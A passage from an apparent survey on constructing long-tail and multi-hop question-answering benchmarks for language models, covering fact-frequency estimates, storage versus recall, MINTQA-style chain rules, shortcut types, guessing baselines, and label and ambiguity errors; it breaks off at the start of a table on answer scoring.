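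When a model's training data is secret, researchers have to estimate how often it mentions a fact by counting mentions in an open collection. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) does this for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with counts from OLMo's data, without knowing how far the collections overlap. Some evidence supports the approach. Kandpal and colleagues compared counts for TriviaQA questions across five text collections and found that the questions ranked in much the same order in each (rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97). But most TriviaQA questions ask about facts with at least a hundred relevant documents. The agreement may be weaker for facts with only one or two, because a single web page changes those counts substantially.

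### Early findings on frequency and accuracy

Early studies found that models answered more accurately when the facts were more common. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had ten relevant documents in its training data and more than 55% of those that had 10,000. On the Head-to-Tail benchmark, GPT-4 scored 40.3% on questions about the most popular entities, 33.4% on the middle group and 19.0% on the least popular. The popularity of the relation made no consistent difference.

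Kandpal and colleagues tested whether removing relevant documents from the training data makes a model less accurate, since questions about rarely mentioned facts might simply be harder. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the original data. The two models differed little on questions that had few, because the first model rarely answered those correctly either. On Natural Questions, people who could read the background text were most accurate on the rarest questions, which also suggests that those questions are not inherently harder.

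A rare fact may still be easy to guess. Mallen and colleagues found that models did well on PopQA's "country" questions however obscure the subject was, probably because names give clues to nationality and location. Rare facts are therefore more useful when they involve relations with many plausible answers, such as "author" or "director".

Both groups' conclusions about larger models now look too pessimistic. On PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that increasing a model's size did little for long-tail knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM's results on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that a model of the same kind would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people.

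### Current models store more than they recall

More recent models hold far more rare facts than these forecasts implied. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tried to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it holds but can't produce. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then asking it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without that text, two in each direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). To pass the recall test, the model had to get all four right in more than half of its gradable attempts.

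By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts, those from the least-viewed fifth of the pages, and 99.5% of the popular ones, from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. It therefore directly recalled about 60% of all the rare facts, stored but did not directly recall another 35%, and lacked only 5.5%.

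The 35% is probably too high for a multi-hop test, which usually needs each fact in only one direction. GPT-5, for example, did better on questions that followed the order of the original text (82.9%) than on reversed ones (74%). The storage figure may also be slightly too high, because the article's text might help a model guess. Even the least-viewed fifth consists of facts that appear in Wikipedia, so the results are weak evidence about facts that appear only on a few obscure websites.

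Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, found a similar gap by examining OLMo 2's internal activations. They defined a rare entity as one whose name appears exactly once in the model's entire training data. This definition is about as strict as possible, although it overlooks other spellings of the same name. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the activations. The probe scored 84% on rare facts, while the model's own answers were right only 54% of the time. This suggests that the answers understate what the model has learned, but the two figures come from different tasks, so the 30-point gap is not the share of facts that the model knows but can't express. The gap narrowed in larger versions of the model.

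In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked beyond Wikipedia to web documents that a standard quality filter would discard. They found 1,094 questions on which sources disagree and asked 32 models to answer them without documents. The three strongest models (Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) gave a correct answer 97–98% of the time, and gave both versions of the answer about half the time.

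The low failure rate is less impressive than it looks because the filter sorts documents, and a poor document may contain a well-known fact. For example, one question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which sources give as 26 or 27 August 1910. The researchers also kept a question only if authoritative public sources supported both answers. Answers that give only one version are better evidence about rare knowledge, since the missing version is often the less common one. Models were more likely to give both versions when more documents in the collection supported the less common one.

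### Remembering can look like reasoning

The distinction between storing and recalling a fact changes how to read a failed multi-hop question. The chance that a model has a fact available in a closed-book test is itself a product:

*P*(available) = *P*(stored) × *P*(recalled, given that it is stored)

For new facts, the first factor is close to zero. For rare facts, it may be close to one in a strong current model, so wrong answers often come from failing to recall the fact.

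Reasoning before answering helps models recall facts they have stored. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but not recalled directly, at least in models trained to reason. It helped with only 5–20% of the facts that the model had not stored. The benefit was larger for rare facts than for popular ones. All of the questions were single-hop, so answering them did not require linking facts.

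Comparing a model's accuracy on long-tail multi-hop questions with and without a chain of thought is common, but it is an unreliable test of reasoning. Some of the improvement may come from remembering individual facts rather than combining them. Testing on new facts largely avoids this problem, as in *LIVESEARCHBENCH*, where a chain of thought barely helped.

### Why rarity has to be measured again

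A label such as "unpopular" describes how rarely a fact appears in a body of text, but how much a model learns from that text depends on the model. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. On the questions that Pan and colleagues collected, the failure rate of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models fell from 81% at 2 billion parameters to 8.5% at 397 billion. A large model may therefore know most of a set of facts that a small model released the same year mostly does not know.

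The counts also go out of date. WiTQA's counts come from a copy of Wikipedia made in October 2021, and a local politician with two mentions then may be a government minister today. Changes in training methods could also make rare facts more common. Pan and colleagues cite several projects that recycle documents rejected by quality filters into new training data. Builders who reuse an old long-tail benchmark need to recount how often its facts appear in recent text and ask the model under test about each fact separately.

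### Rare facts compared with new ones

New facts rule out memory more reliably than rare ones, because a model may well have learned a rare fact but can't have learned one newer than its training data. Gemini 3 Pro stores rare facts at a rate that would give it both facts behind a two-hop question about 89% of the time, assuming that the two are independent.

In a multiple-choice test by Ye and colleagues, the largest OLMo 2 model correctly answered 80–83% of questions drawn from its training data and about 44% of questions about events after its release. The real difference is probably smaller, because the researchers had removed every new question that any of three OLMo 2 models could answer in an open-ended format.

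Many new facts replace older versions that the model has memorised, and those outdated memories interfere with its answers. Rare facts that don't change, such as where a minor novelist studied, avoid this problem because they have no earlier version.

Search systems also struggle with rare facts. When Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top passage from a Wikipedia search, its accuracy fell from 26.5% to 14.3% on entities with 15 to 100 links, and from 22.1% to 18.2% on those with fewer than three. Maekawa and colleagues found that search did worst on obscure facts about well-known entities, because it had to pick out the right passage from many about the same person or place. For the question about Bush's university, it returned a passage about his presidential library, and GPT-3.5 changed its answer from Yale, which was correct, to Texas A&M.

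A benchmark builder can choose facts that are both new and rarely mentioned, but obscure facts probably reach Wikidata late, so a reliable start date matters even more for them.

Rare facts, unlike new ones, can test reasoning from memory. A model may know two moderately rare facts separately without having seen them together, because a text that mentions one is unlikely to mention the other.

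## Joining facts into questions that need every step

A program turns a list of new or rare facts into a multi-hop test by joining triplets into chains, so that the object of one is the subject of the next. In many chains, a model can reach the answer without using every triplet, so test builders restrict which triplets the program may join.

### MINTQA's four rules

Write a chain as *e*<sub>0</sub> → *e*<sub>1</sub> → … → *e*<sub>*k*</sub>, where the question names *e*<sub>0</sub>, the answer is *e*<sub>*k*</sub>, and each arrow is a triplet. He and colleagues impose four rules in MINTQA:

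1. The object of each triplet is the subject of the next. For example, (Gmina Szypliszki, country, Poland) can come before (Poland, capital, Warsaw).
2. No entity appears twice. Otherwise the program could ask for the spouse of Otto of Greece's spouse, who is Otto.
3. No chain lies inside another. A benchmark that asks for the capital of the country containing Gmina Szypliszki can't also ask which river flows through that capital.
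4. No single triplet links *e*<sub>0</sub> to *e*<sub>*k*</sub>. If the knowledge graph had a triplet joining Gmina Szypliszki directly to Warsaw, the program would discard the chain.

The third rule still lets chains share an ending. One four-hop question in MINTQA starts from a game studio in Seoul and another from a book published in Barcelona. Both cities belong to the Creative Cities Network, so both chains continue to its operator, UNESCO, and then to UNESCO's operating area, "worldwide". Trivedi and colleagues limited such repetition in MuSiQue by using each bridge entity in at most 25 multi-hop questions and each single-hop question in at most 100.

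The fourth rule checks only the two ends of the chain. One MINTQA chain goes from Patricia Florence Suthers to her sibling Elaine, then to Elaine's mother Elsie, to the United Kingdom and to its highest point, Ben Nevis. But Elsie is also Patricia's mother, and another MINTQA chain contains that triplet. A model can skip Elaine, so the four-hop question needs only three facts. A stricter rule would forbid any triplet that links two entities more than one step apart in the chain.

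Other papers add their own rules. *MQuAKE* (2023), which tests whether a change to one stored fact carries over to related questions, bars chains that use the same relation twice and allows a country as an object only in the last two hops. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026), a study of search models, excludes redundant pairs of relations such as "the spouse of a mother", who is usually the father. It also uses only relations with a single object, so that every hop has one answer. Finally, it runs a keyword search on the question alone and removes the question if the document for the last hop appears in the top ten results, because a search system could then skip the earlier hops.

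### Links that are missing from the graph

A model may have learned links from its training text that are missing from the Wikidata knowledge graph. One MINTQA question starts from the 2008 FA Trophy Final, an English football match. The chain goes to Wembley Stadium, then to its owner, the Football Association, then to England and its capital, London. The chain passed the fourth rule, so the graph presumably has no triplet joining the match to London. But Wembley is in London, and any match report that mentions this connects the match directly to the answer.

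New facts don't fully solve the problem either. The answer to the AntiLeakBench question about Messi's coach is Gerardo Martino, who had already coached Messi at Barcelona in 2013–14 and later with Argentina. A model with a 2022 cutoff could not know that either man would join Inter Miami, but its training data would contain many articles describing Martino as Messi's coach. It could answer correctly from those older articles without using the new facts.

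Checking text as well as the graph helps to find direct links between a question's start and its answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, discard questions where the two appear together in any document of a very large collection. Gu and colleagues avoid stored links by inventing the names. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models perform multi-step reasoning, describes work in which performance fell nearly threefold once researchers removed direct links between the first and last entities.

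### Kinds of shortcut

A stored link is one of four common shortcuts. The others don't require the model to know anything about the particular chain.

| Shortcut | How the model finds the answer | Example | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored direct link | It remembers the start and the answer together | The 2008 FA Trophy Final and London | Look for both names in the same documents |
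| Frequent answer | It gives the most common answer to questions of that kind | "United Kingdom" for a question about citizenship | Score a program that always gives the most common answer |
| Clue in half of the question | It uses the starting name or the last relation alone | A Polish place name and Warsaw | Remove the other half and ask again |
| Answer fixed by its type | It picks the only candidate of the right kind | The only animal in the supplied documents | Add documents about similar entities |

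Names often reveal the bridge entity. "Gmina" is the Polish word for a municipality, so a model can infer Poland, and then Warsaw, from the name Gmina Szypliszki without any stored facts about the place. Another MINTQA question is about which language people use in the country where *De grote Gwen en Geraldine show* received an award nomination. The intended steps are to identify the Dutch Podcast Award and then the Netherlands, but the title is in Dutch, which is the answer.

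The last step of a question can also make the answer easy to guess. In MINTQA, one chain goes from the company SEOlytics to its parent organisation, then to Germany, Europe and a continent that borders Europe. A model given only "Which continent borders the continent where…" has few plausible answers to choose from, and Asia is an obvious guess.

### How builders discovered the problem

Much of the early evidence came from HotpotQA, which gave each question two gold paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained a model that read each paragraph separately, so it couldn't combine facts from different paragraphs. It still scored 67.1 F1, less than three points below the best system they listed. People didn't always need both gold paragraphs either. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 with all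 ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1 with one of the gold paragraphs removed.

The researchers then examined 100 questions in which a bridge entity linked the gold paragraphs. Only 27 needed both hops. In 35, the distractors were too weak, usually because only one paragraph described the right type of thing. For example, one question was about the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects, and only one of the ten paragraphs was about an animal. Another 26 questions contained conditions that the model could ignore, and eight were about a single fact. The remaining four had wrong or ambiguous answers.

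Better distractors had only a limited effect. When Min and colleagues chose paragraphs that misled their model, its score fell to 46.8. Retraining with similar distractors raised the score to 60.1, although the model had gained no ability to combine paragraphs. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) found a related problem in several multi-hop systems, which often answered a HotpotQA question correctly but failed its sub-questions.

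MuSiQue was partly a response to these findings. To check that the second sub-question depended on the first, Trivedi and colleagues deleted the name of the bridge entity and gave trained models the gold paragraph with nine distractors. They dropped the sub-question if the models could still answer it well, and kept only 26.5%. They also took distractors from paragraphs that contained answers to other questions, so that more than one entity of the right kind appeared.

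A model that could use only one paragraph scored 32.0 on the finished MuSiQue benchmark, compared with 64.8 on HotpotQA and 60.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Without the deletion check, its score on MuSiQue rose to 59.2. A program wrote the questions for that comparison, so the two versions differed slightly in other ways. Trivedi and colleagues also kept sub-questions and their answers from appearing in both the training and test sets. With an ordinary random split, the one-paragraph model scored 85.1.

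The deletion check works equally well for questions built from Wikidata. "Who coaches the team?" has thousands of possible answers once the team's name is deleted, whereas "What is the capital of the country?" has about 200, some far more likely than others. Builders should run the check on the model they want to test.

### What guessing alone could score

Statistics from He and colleagues suggest that guessing is a particular problem in MINTQA-pop. They count the distinct tokens (words or parts of words) in the correct answers and compare this count with the one for MINTQA-ti. They also divide the total number of answer tokens by the number of distinct ones to find how often each token appears on average.

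| Hops | MINTQA-pop questions | Distinct tokens | Uses per token | MINTQA-ti questions | Distinct tokens | Uses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,894 | 3,398 | 3.4 | 3,949 | 1,710 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 4,428 | 420 | 14.9 | 2,198 | 1,004 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 4,664 | 228 | 27.2 | 2,057 | 996 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 2,901 | 210 | 26.7 | 2,275 | 809 | 6.3 |

The 4,664 three-hop questions in MINTQA-pop use only 228 distinct answer tokens, while the 5,894 one-hop questions use 3,398. This is probably because many entities can lead to the same one at each hop. Thousands of towns and people lead to fewer than 200 countries, and each country leads to one highest point and usually one capital. "Country" and "capital" are the most common relations in MINTQA, and the United Kingdom is the most common entity. The range of answers narrows much less in MINTQA-ti, perhaps because new triplets less often follow the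 path from country to capital.

The average three-hop answer in MINTQA-pop is only 1.33 tokens long, so the number of different answers is probably in the low hundreds. Token counts don't give the exact number, since "New Zealand" uses two tokens and other names may share one of them.

To measure how much this helps a guesser, a builder can calculate the score for always giving the most common answer. If answer *a* is correct for *n*<sub>*a*</sub> of the *N* questions, the baseline is:

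*B* = max<sub>*a*</sub> *n*<sub>*a*</sub> / *N*

If 228 answers were equally common, *B* would be only 0.4%, but answers are rarely spread so evenly. If the second most common answer appeared half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, *B* would be about 17%. This is an estimate based on the published token count and an assumed distribution. He and colleagues report that accuracy on MINTQA-pop falls to 20.03% at three hops and 16.41% at four, so a baseline near 17% would change how to read those scores.

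A model can guess better than this because it also sees what kind of answer the question wants. Suppose that 40 of 100 questions ask for a capital, 30 for a continent and 30 for a highest point. The most common answers are London (12 questions), Europe (18) and Ben Nevis (6). Always answering "Europe" scores 18%, but giving the most common answer for each relation scores 12 + 18 + 6 = 36%. The general formula is:

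*B*<sub>rel</sub> = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*r*</sub> max<sub>*a*</sub> *n*<sub>*r,a*</sub>

Here *n*<sub>*r,a*</sub> is the number of questions that end in relation *r* and have answer *a*. The builder should find the most common answers in one half of the questions and calculate the score on the other half. Otherwise, the guess is always correct for any relation that appears only once. To lower the baseline, the builder can cap how many questions share an answer.

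Repeated endings also make scores harder to interpret. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 30.0% of MINTQA-pop's three-hop questions with one popular fact but only 3.2% of those with two, even though popular facts should make questions easier. This may be because the two groups mostly end in different relations, and a few hard endings account for many of the questions with two popular facts. If 200 questions end with the river beside the same capital, a model that doesn't know that river will probably fail nearly all of them.

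### Questions with several conditions

A builder can also combine facts without chaining them. *LIVESEARCHBENCH* has three levels of question, and only the highest includes an extra hop in the usual sense. Let *E* be the set of triplets in the newer Wikidata snapshot.

Level 1 asks for one fact with a single answer:

|{ *b* : (*a*, *r*, *b*) ∈ *E* }| = 1

Level 2 gives several conditions and asks for the only entity that meets all of them. With two conditions, the formula is:

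*S*<sub>1</sub> = { *x* : (*a*, *r*<sub>1</sub>, *x*) ∈ *E* }, *S*<sub>2</sub> = { *x* : (*a*′, *r*<sub>2</sub>, *x*) ∈ *E* }, |*S*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>2</sub>| = 1

In the benchmark's example, the question is which footballer has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr. Each club gives a set of players, and Cristiano Ronaldo is the only one in all three sets.

Level 3 makes some conditions vaguer, which enlarges their sets, and then adds another condition so that one answer remains:

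*S*<sub>1</sub>′ = fuzz(*S*<sub>1</sub>), *S*<sub>2</sub>′ = fuzz(*S*<sub>2</sub>), |*S*<sub>1</sub>′ ∩ *S*<sub>2</sub>′ ∩ *S*<sub>3</sub>| = 1

In the football example, "Al Nassr" becomes "a Saudi Arabian club", and the question adds Manchester United. The model now has to connect the player to a club and the club to its country.

The program adds conditions one at a time and stops when a single entity is left. The last condition is therefore necessary, but an earlier one may be redundant. A builder can check by removing each condition in turn. If only one entity still fits, the question doesn't need that condition.

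Even a necessary condition may not affect the answer of a model trained on older data. Ángel Di María has also played for Manchester United, Real Madrid and Juventus, so the condition about playing in Saudi Arabia separates Ronaldo from him. But Di María joined Juventus in July 2022, and Ronaldo moved to Al Nassr several months later. In the training data of a model with an early 2022 cutoff, probably only Ronaldo would match the first three clubs, so the model could answer correctly without information about either move. *LIVESEARCHBENCH* can have this problem because it starts each question from one new triplet but can take the other conditions from anywhere in the newer snapshot.

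A later version, *An Automated Pipeline for Provably Retrieval-Dependent Benchmark Construction over Dynamic Knowledge*, has 1,000 questions at three levels and again checks that each answer is unique. This check guarantees that Wikidata contains only one correct answer, but a model may still be able to give that answer without looking it up.

### Is an intersection multi-hop reasoning?

Researchers often count such questions as multi-hop. *Improving Embedded Knowledge Graph Multi-hop Question Answering by introducing Relational Chain Reasoning* (2021) describes an older multi-hop benchmark in which about 45% of questions join conditions and another 45% form chains. If a hop is a fact that the model must use, a question with two necessary conditions has two hops.

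But intersections and chains require different kinds of work. To find Messi's coach, the model must identify his club before it can look for the coach. To find a player who was at both Real Madrid and Juventus, it can check the clubs in either order, because there is no bridge entity linking one step to the next. Trivedi and colleagues required later steps in MuSiQue to depend on earlier answers, and by that standard a plain intersection doesn't test connected reasoning.

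Missing knowledge also affects the two types of question differently. A model that doesn't know Messi's club has little to go on, but a model that can't check one condition of an intersection may still have a short list of candidates. If three players meet the other conditions, a random guess has a one-in-three chance of being correct, and the model may do better if the answer is the most famous of the three.

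*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that misleading instructions about which documents to focus on hurt performance more on MuSiQue's chained questions than on questions about events, where the evidence is spread across documents without forming a chain. This is some evidence that models handle the two structures differently, but the sets of questions differ in other ways too, so the structure may not be the only cause.

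*LIVESEARCHBENCH* scores also show that its levels don't simply measure the number of reasoning steps. On the 2025 questions, the larger Qwen models averaged 18.8% at level 1, 21.0% at level 2 and 11.0% at level 3. The researchers suggest that level 1 contains more obscure entities, while the extra conditions at level 2 help a search system find the right page. Level 3 has only 50 questions in each batch, so each question is worth two percentage points. Benchmarks that contain both intersections and chains should report scores for each separately.

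### Where to put the unfamiliar fact

Chains can mix facts that a model knows with facts that it doesn't. In MINTQA-ti, the new fact can come at any point:

| Chain | Old or new |
|---|---|
| CineKink NYC → New York City → United States | new, old |
| Sanna Aunesluoma → Espoo → Union of the Baltic Cities | old, new |
| Hykjeberget → Dalarna County Administrative Board → Falun → Hamina | old, old, new |
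| SEOlytics → Sistrix → Germany → Europe → Asia | new, new, old, old |

Wu and colleagues always put the updated fact first in AntiLeakBench and then follow whatever claims connect to it.

An unfamiliar fact is useful only if the answer depends on it. In the SEOlytics chain, the first two facts are new, but replacing Germany with France or Spain still leads to Europe and then to Asia, so a model could answer correctly with only a vague idea that SEOlytics is European. The Messi question is better in this respect, because replacing Inter Miami with Paris Saint-Germain changes the coach. Builders can test this automatically by substituting other plausible objects for the new one and counting how often the final answer changes.

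The last fact always passes this test, because its object is the answer. For example, a model may know that Dalarna County's administration operates Hykjeberget and has its headquarters in Falun, but it can't infer from these facts that Falun is twinned with Hamina. If only one fact in a chain can be unfamiliar, it should therefore usually be the last, and its relation should have many possible answers.

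That still leaves the earlier facts in the model's memory, so a correct answer wouldn't show that the model could find them in documents. A test of that ability should use unfamiliar facts throughout the chain.

When a program builds a chain by following triplets forward from an obscure starting point, the later facts tend to be more familiar. This is because countries and large cities have many incoming links, so chains often lead to them. A builder can avoid this by choosing an unfamiliar final fact first and working backwards to find entities that lead to it.

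A one-hop question can't mix old and new facts, which complicates comparisons between mixed and unmixed questions. He and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B the gold documents and found that it did worse on mixed questions than on questions made entirely of old or entirely of new facts. They suggest that the model struggled to decide when to rely on memory, but all the one-hop questions were in the two unmixed groups, which may explain much of the difference.

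The position of a fact may also matter. *Omanic* (2026) tested models on four-hop questions with an answer for each step and found that errors carry forward and that models make more mistakes on later hops. A low score on questions whose last fact is new could therefore be due to that fact's position as well as its novelty. To separate the two effects, a benchmark builder needs questions with the same number of hops that place the new fact in each position in turn, along with questions that contain no new facts.

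## Writing the questions and checking the answers

After a program chooses a chain of triplets, someone has to turn it into a question and record a reference answer. Mistakes at this stage look like mistakes by the model being tested, because a good answer to a faulty question scores zero.

### Templates and model-written questions

Wu and colleagues wrote a fixed template for each relation in AntiLeakBench. A triplet about a footballer's club becomes "What sports team is … a member of?" Multi-hop questions nest one relation inside another, as in "the headquarter of the sports team that Kevin Luckassen is a member of".

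Questions generated from templates sound unnatural, but their wording follows the triplets exactly. A template can't drop a hop or give away the bridge entity. Questions about old and new facts are also worded the same way, so phrasing can't explain a difference between their scores. The main risk is that a flaw in one template spoils every question that uses it.

MINTQA used GPT-4o to write its questions, giving it one worked example for each number of hops. The aim was to get more variety than templates offer, at a lower cost than human writers. But a language model can change the meaning of a question without anyone noticing. For example, it might turn "head coach" into "who leads the team?", which also fits the captain.

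*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* used tighter rules for its two sets of long-chain questions, HotpotQA-Long and 2Wiki-Long. The model writing the questions could name only the starting entity and had to use every relation in order. It then reviewed its questions and rejected any that named an intermediate entity or read unnaturally. Even so, this question passed: Hagen Site is in a county whose seat was the headquarters of a rail division that reached a town on a river, so how long is that river? The intended chain runs from Glendive, the county seat, to Livingston and then to the Yellowstone River. But Glendive is also on the Yellowstone, so a model can skip the railway step and still give the right length.

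### MINTQA's check

After GPT-4o writes a MINTQA question, a model must recover the stored answer from the source text. If it can't, GPT-4o rewrites the question up to three times, and the builders drop the item if no version works. Multi-hop items also need a sub-question for each fact, and all of these must pass. This process removed 138 items (about 0.8%) from MINTQA-pop and 67 (about 0.6%) from MINTQA-ti.

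These low figures could mean that GPT-4o writes good questions, or that the check is easy to pass. It certainly lets several kinds of fault through:

- If the source text contains the same error as the triplet, the model recovers the error.
- If a question has three correct answers, it passes as long as the model gives the stored one.
- If a question gives away the bridge entity ("Who coaches Inter Miami, the team Messi plays for?"), it becomes easier to pass.
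- If two people share a name, the model never notices, because the text it reads is about the right one.

The checker also seems to have been GPT-4o itself, which would tend to read an awkward sentence the way it had meant it.

Retries make the check more lenient on items with faulty facts, because rewording can't correct the facts and each retry gives the item another chance to pass by luck. If such an item has a 20% chance of passing each time, its chance of getting into the benchmark with one attempt and three retries is 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 59%.

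A database query can catch some of what MINTQA's check misses. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KGQAGen, a question generator in which GPT-4.1 writes a question, its answers and a query in SPARQL, the language for searching Wikidata. The program runs the query and keeps the item only if the results match the answers exactly. A smaller model gets up to three attempts to repair a failed query. Of 15,451 items, 10,787 (70%) passed.

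This check finds missing answers if Wikidata lists them. But it compares the answers with the query, not with the English question, which may mean something slightly different.

### Several right answers

The British royal arms have two supporters, a lion and a unicorn. Zhang and colleagues audited an older question set and found that it accepts only the lion, so a model that correctly answers "a unicorn" gets no credit.

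MINTQA's rules for joining triplets don't limit a relation to one object, so some of its questions probably have more than one correct answer. One of its chains ends with a town twinned with Falun, and many towns have several twins.

Benchmark builders can avoid questions with several valid answers by using only relations with a single object, as 2Wiki-Long does, or they can store every valid answer. *DeepAmbigQA* (2025), a set of 3,600 questions, stores them all, up to 43 per question.

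Both approaches depend on Wikidata being complete. If it lists only one of a company's two founders, a program will treat the question as having a single answer and mark the other founder wrong. Wikidata also contains some false entries. Wu and colleagues call these rare, but errors and gaps are probably more common among long-tail facts, which fewer people read and correct. For some obscure facts, such as those Pan and colleagues collected, there is no single agreed answer to record.

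### Facts that change

A correct label can also become wrong over time. The question set WebQSP includes a question about who is president of Peru "now", and the stored answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. AntiLeakBench also has an outdated answer, Gerardo Martino, to its question about Messi's coach.

These errors are especially harmful in a test meant to separate memory from reasoning, because a model that remembers 2024 and answers "Martino" is marked correct, while one that searches the web, finds the current club and coach, and links them correctly is marked wrong.

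Some labels are already out of date when a benchmark is built. AntiLeakBench asks what position Leo Docherty holds and expects "Minister of State for the Armed Forces", a post the British politician took up in March 2024. He lost it after the general election that July, a month before the Wikidata snapshot used to build the benchmark. The supplied article still describes him as the minister, so the question is valid when the model is given that article, but not when it answers closed-book or with a live search.

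MINTQA's new facts come from a June 2024 snapshot. The version that He and colleagues published in July 2026 has the same number of questions as the original, which suggests that they did not replace any that had expired.

The simplest fix is to put a date in the question ("Who coached Messi's club in August 2024?"). Zhang and colleagues propose rerunning the stored queries from time to time, which works if Wikidata's editors have updated the relevant entries.

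### Names that several entities share

Obscure people often share a name with someone better known. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) gives the example of Abe Lincoln, the name of both a musician and the president. If a question about the musician uses only his name, a sensible reader will answer about the president.

In *LongTailQA*, Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) found that between 8% and 30% of the long-tail questions in three single-hop benchmarks, PopQA, WiTQA and EntityQA, referred to an entity whose name was not unique. When they used a knowledge graph to make clear which entity each question meant, accuracy rose by up to 24.7%. Models with retrieval gained significantly more than models answering from memory.

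That difference makes sense because a search for an ambiguous name often returns the wrong person's page, and a few words of description can fix this. A closed-book model gains less because it may have memorised nothing about the obscure person, even when the question makes clear who is meant. Some of the gain may also come from hints in the description, since calling someone a Polish footballer makes their citizenship easier to guess.

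*Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (2024) had a similar problem with EntityQuestions, apparently the set that Xion and colleagues call EntityQA. The set doesn't include Wikidata identifiers, so the researchers kept only the questions whose subject had a name matching exactly one Wikidata entry, about 80% of the total.

A shared name doesn't always make a question ambiguous, because the relation may rule out the other candidates. For example, a question about Abe Lincoln's record label can't be about the president. In a multi-hop question, ambiguity is mostly a risk in the first hop, because the question usually names only the starting entity. A model that starts from the wrong person can follow every later step correctly and still get the wrong answer.

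When a name in a question could refer to more than one entity, builders can add a description, as LongTailQA does, or accept an answer for each possible reading. Half of the questions in *DeepAmbigQA* contain an ambiguous name. For these questions, a program repeats the same chain of steps for each entity with that name and stores all the answers.

### What audits have found

Zhang and colleagues carried out the largest audit of knowledge-graph questions, examining over 1,000 questions from 16 published sets. Two annotators reviewed each question and settled disagreements by discussion. On average, only 57% of the items were correct. The table gives some of their results alongside two checks that builders made of their own benchmarks.

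| Question set | Items checked | Correct | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiLeakBench, single-hop | 100 | 96.7% | Its builders' annotators |
| AntiLeakBench, multi-hop | 100 | 97.3% | Its builders' annotators |
| KGQAGen-10k | 300 | 96.3% | Its builders |
| FreeBaseQA | 60 | 98.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| WebQSP | 100 | 52.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CWQ | 300 | 49.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
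| Dynamic-KGQA | 60 | 45.0% | Zhang and colleagues |

WebQSP and CWQ matter most here because around 30 papers between 2023 and 2025 used one or both to test systems that combine language models with knowledge graphs. Both rest on Freebase, a knowledge base that closed in 2016, so some of their answers are out of date. Dynamic-KGQA, which used language models to write its questions, also has errors, but age can't explain them because it dates from 2025. One question asks for an actor who starred in *The Hospital* and was born in the same country as Albert Einstein. The stored answer is George C. Scott, but he was born in the United States and Einstein was born in Germany.

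The individual figures are rough, because with 60 items the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. The paper also contains errors. A score of 98.7% is impossible with 60 items, and the score for another set, MetaQA, is 20% in one place and 25% in another. The audit seems to count some vague questions as incorrect, so 57% probably understates how many of the stored answers are true. Even allowing for these problems, a set with so many faulty items is unreliable.

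A question set can have accurate labels and still be a poor test of reasoning. FreeBaseQA has the best score in the table, but its questions are so simple that GPT-4o answered 90% of them without the knowledge graph.

AntiLeakBench's figures are averages across three graduate students, who rarely disagreed. The students judged whether each answer was right according to the supplied article, and the Docherty question meets that standard. Their check therefore shows that the questions match their documents, which is what AntiLeakBench's own experiment needed, but it is much weaker evidence that the answers are true.

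### Checking with a second model

Human checking is slow, so *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* used a second language model, from a different family, to check its questions. A DeepSeek model wrote the questions and kept those that it could answer from the gold documents and judged to have a single answer. An OpenAI model then repeated both tests. In the HotpotQA-Long pool, 98% of the questions passed, but only 62% did in the 2Wiki-Long pool.

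The second figure is striking because every question in that pool had already passed the first model's check, and because single-object relations should make the answers unique. These pass rates measure agreement between two models, and the second may have rejected some good questions. That matters little to a benchmark builder, since a program can always generate more. But the 62% figure suggests that a model's approval of its own questions can be weak evidence of their quality, and MINTQA seems to have relied on that kind of approval.

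### Three ways to score an answer

Even when the stored answer is correct, a program has to decide whether the model's answer matches it. AntiLeakBench uses exact match, which accepts only the stored answer or one of its listed aliases. MINTQA counts an answer as correct if the stored answer appears anywhere in the model's output. Zhang and colleagues use exact match first, then ask GPT-4o-mini whether each answer that failed means the same thing as the stored one.

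The three rules give different results even on ordinary answers. The first two rows below use questions from the audit, and the last two show how a string search can give the wrong result.

| Stored answer | Model's answer | Exact match | String appears | Competent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
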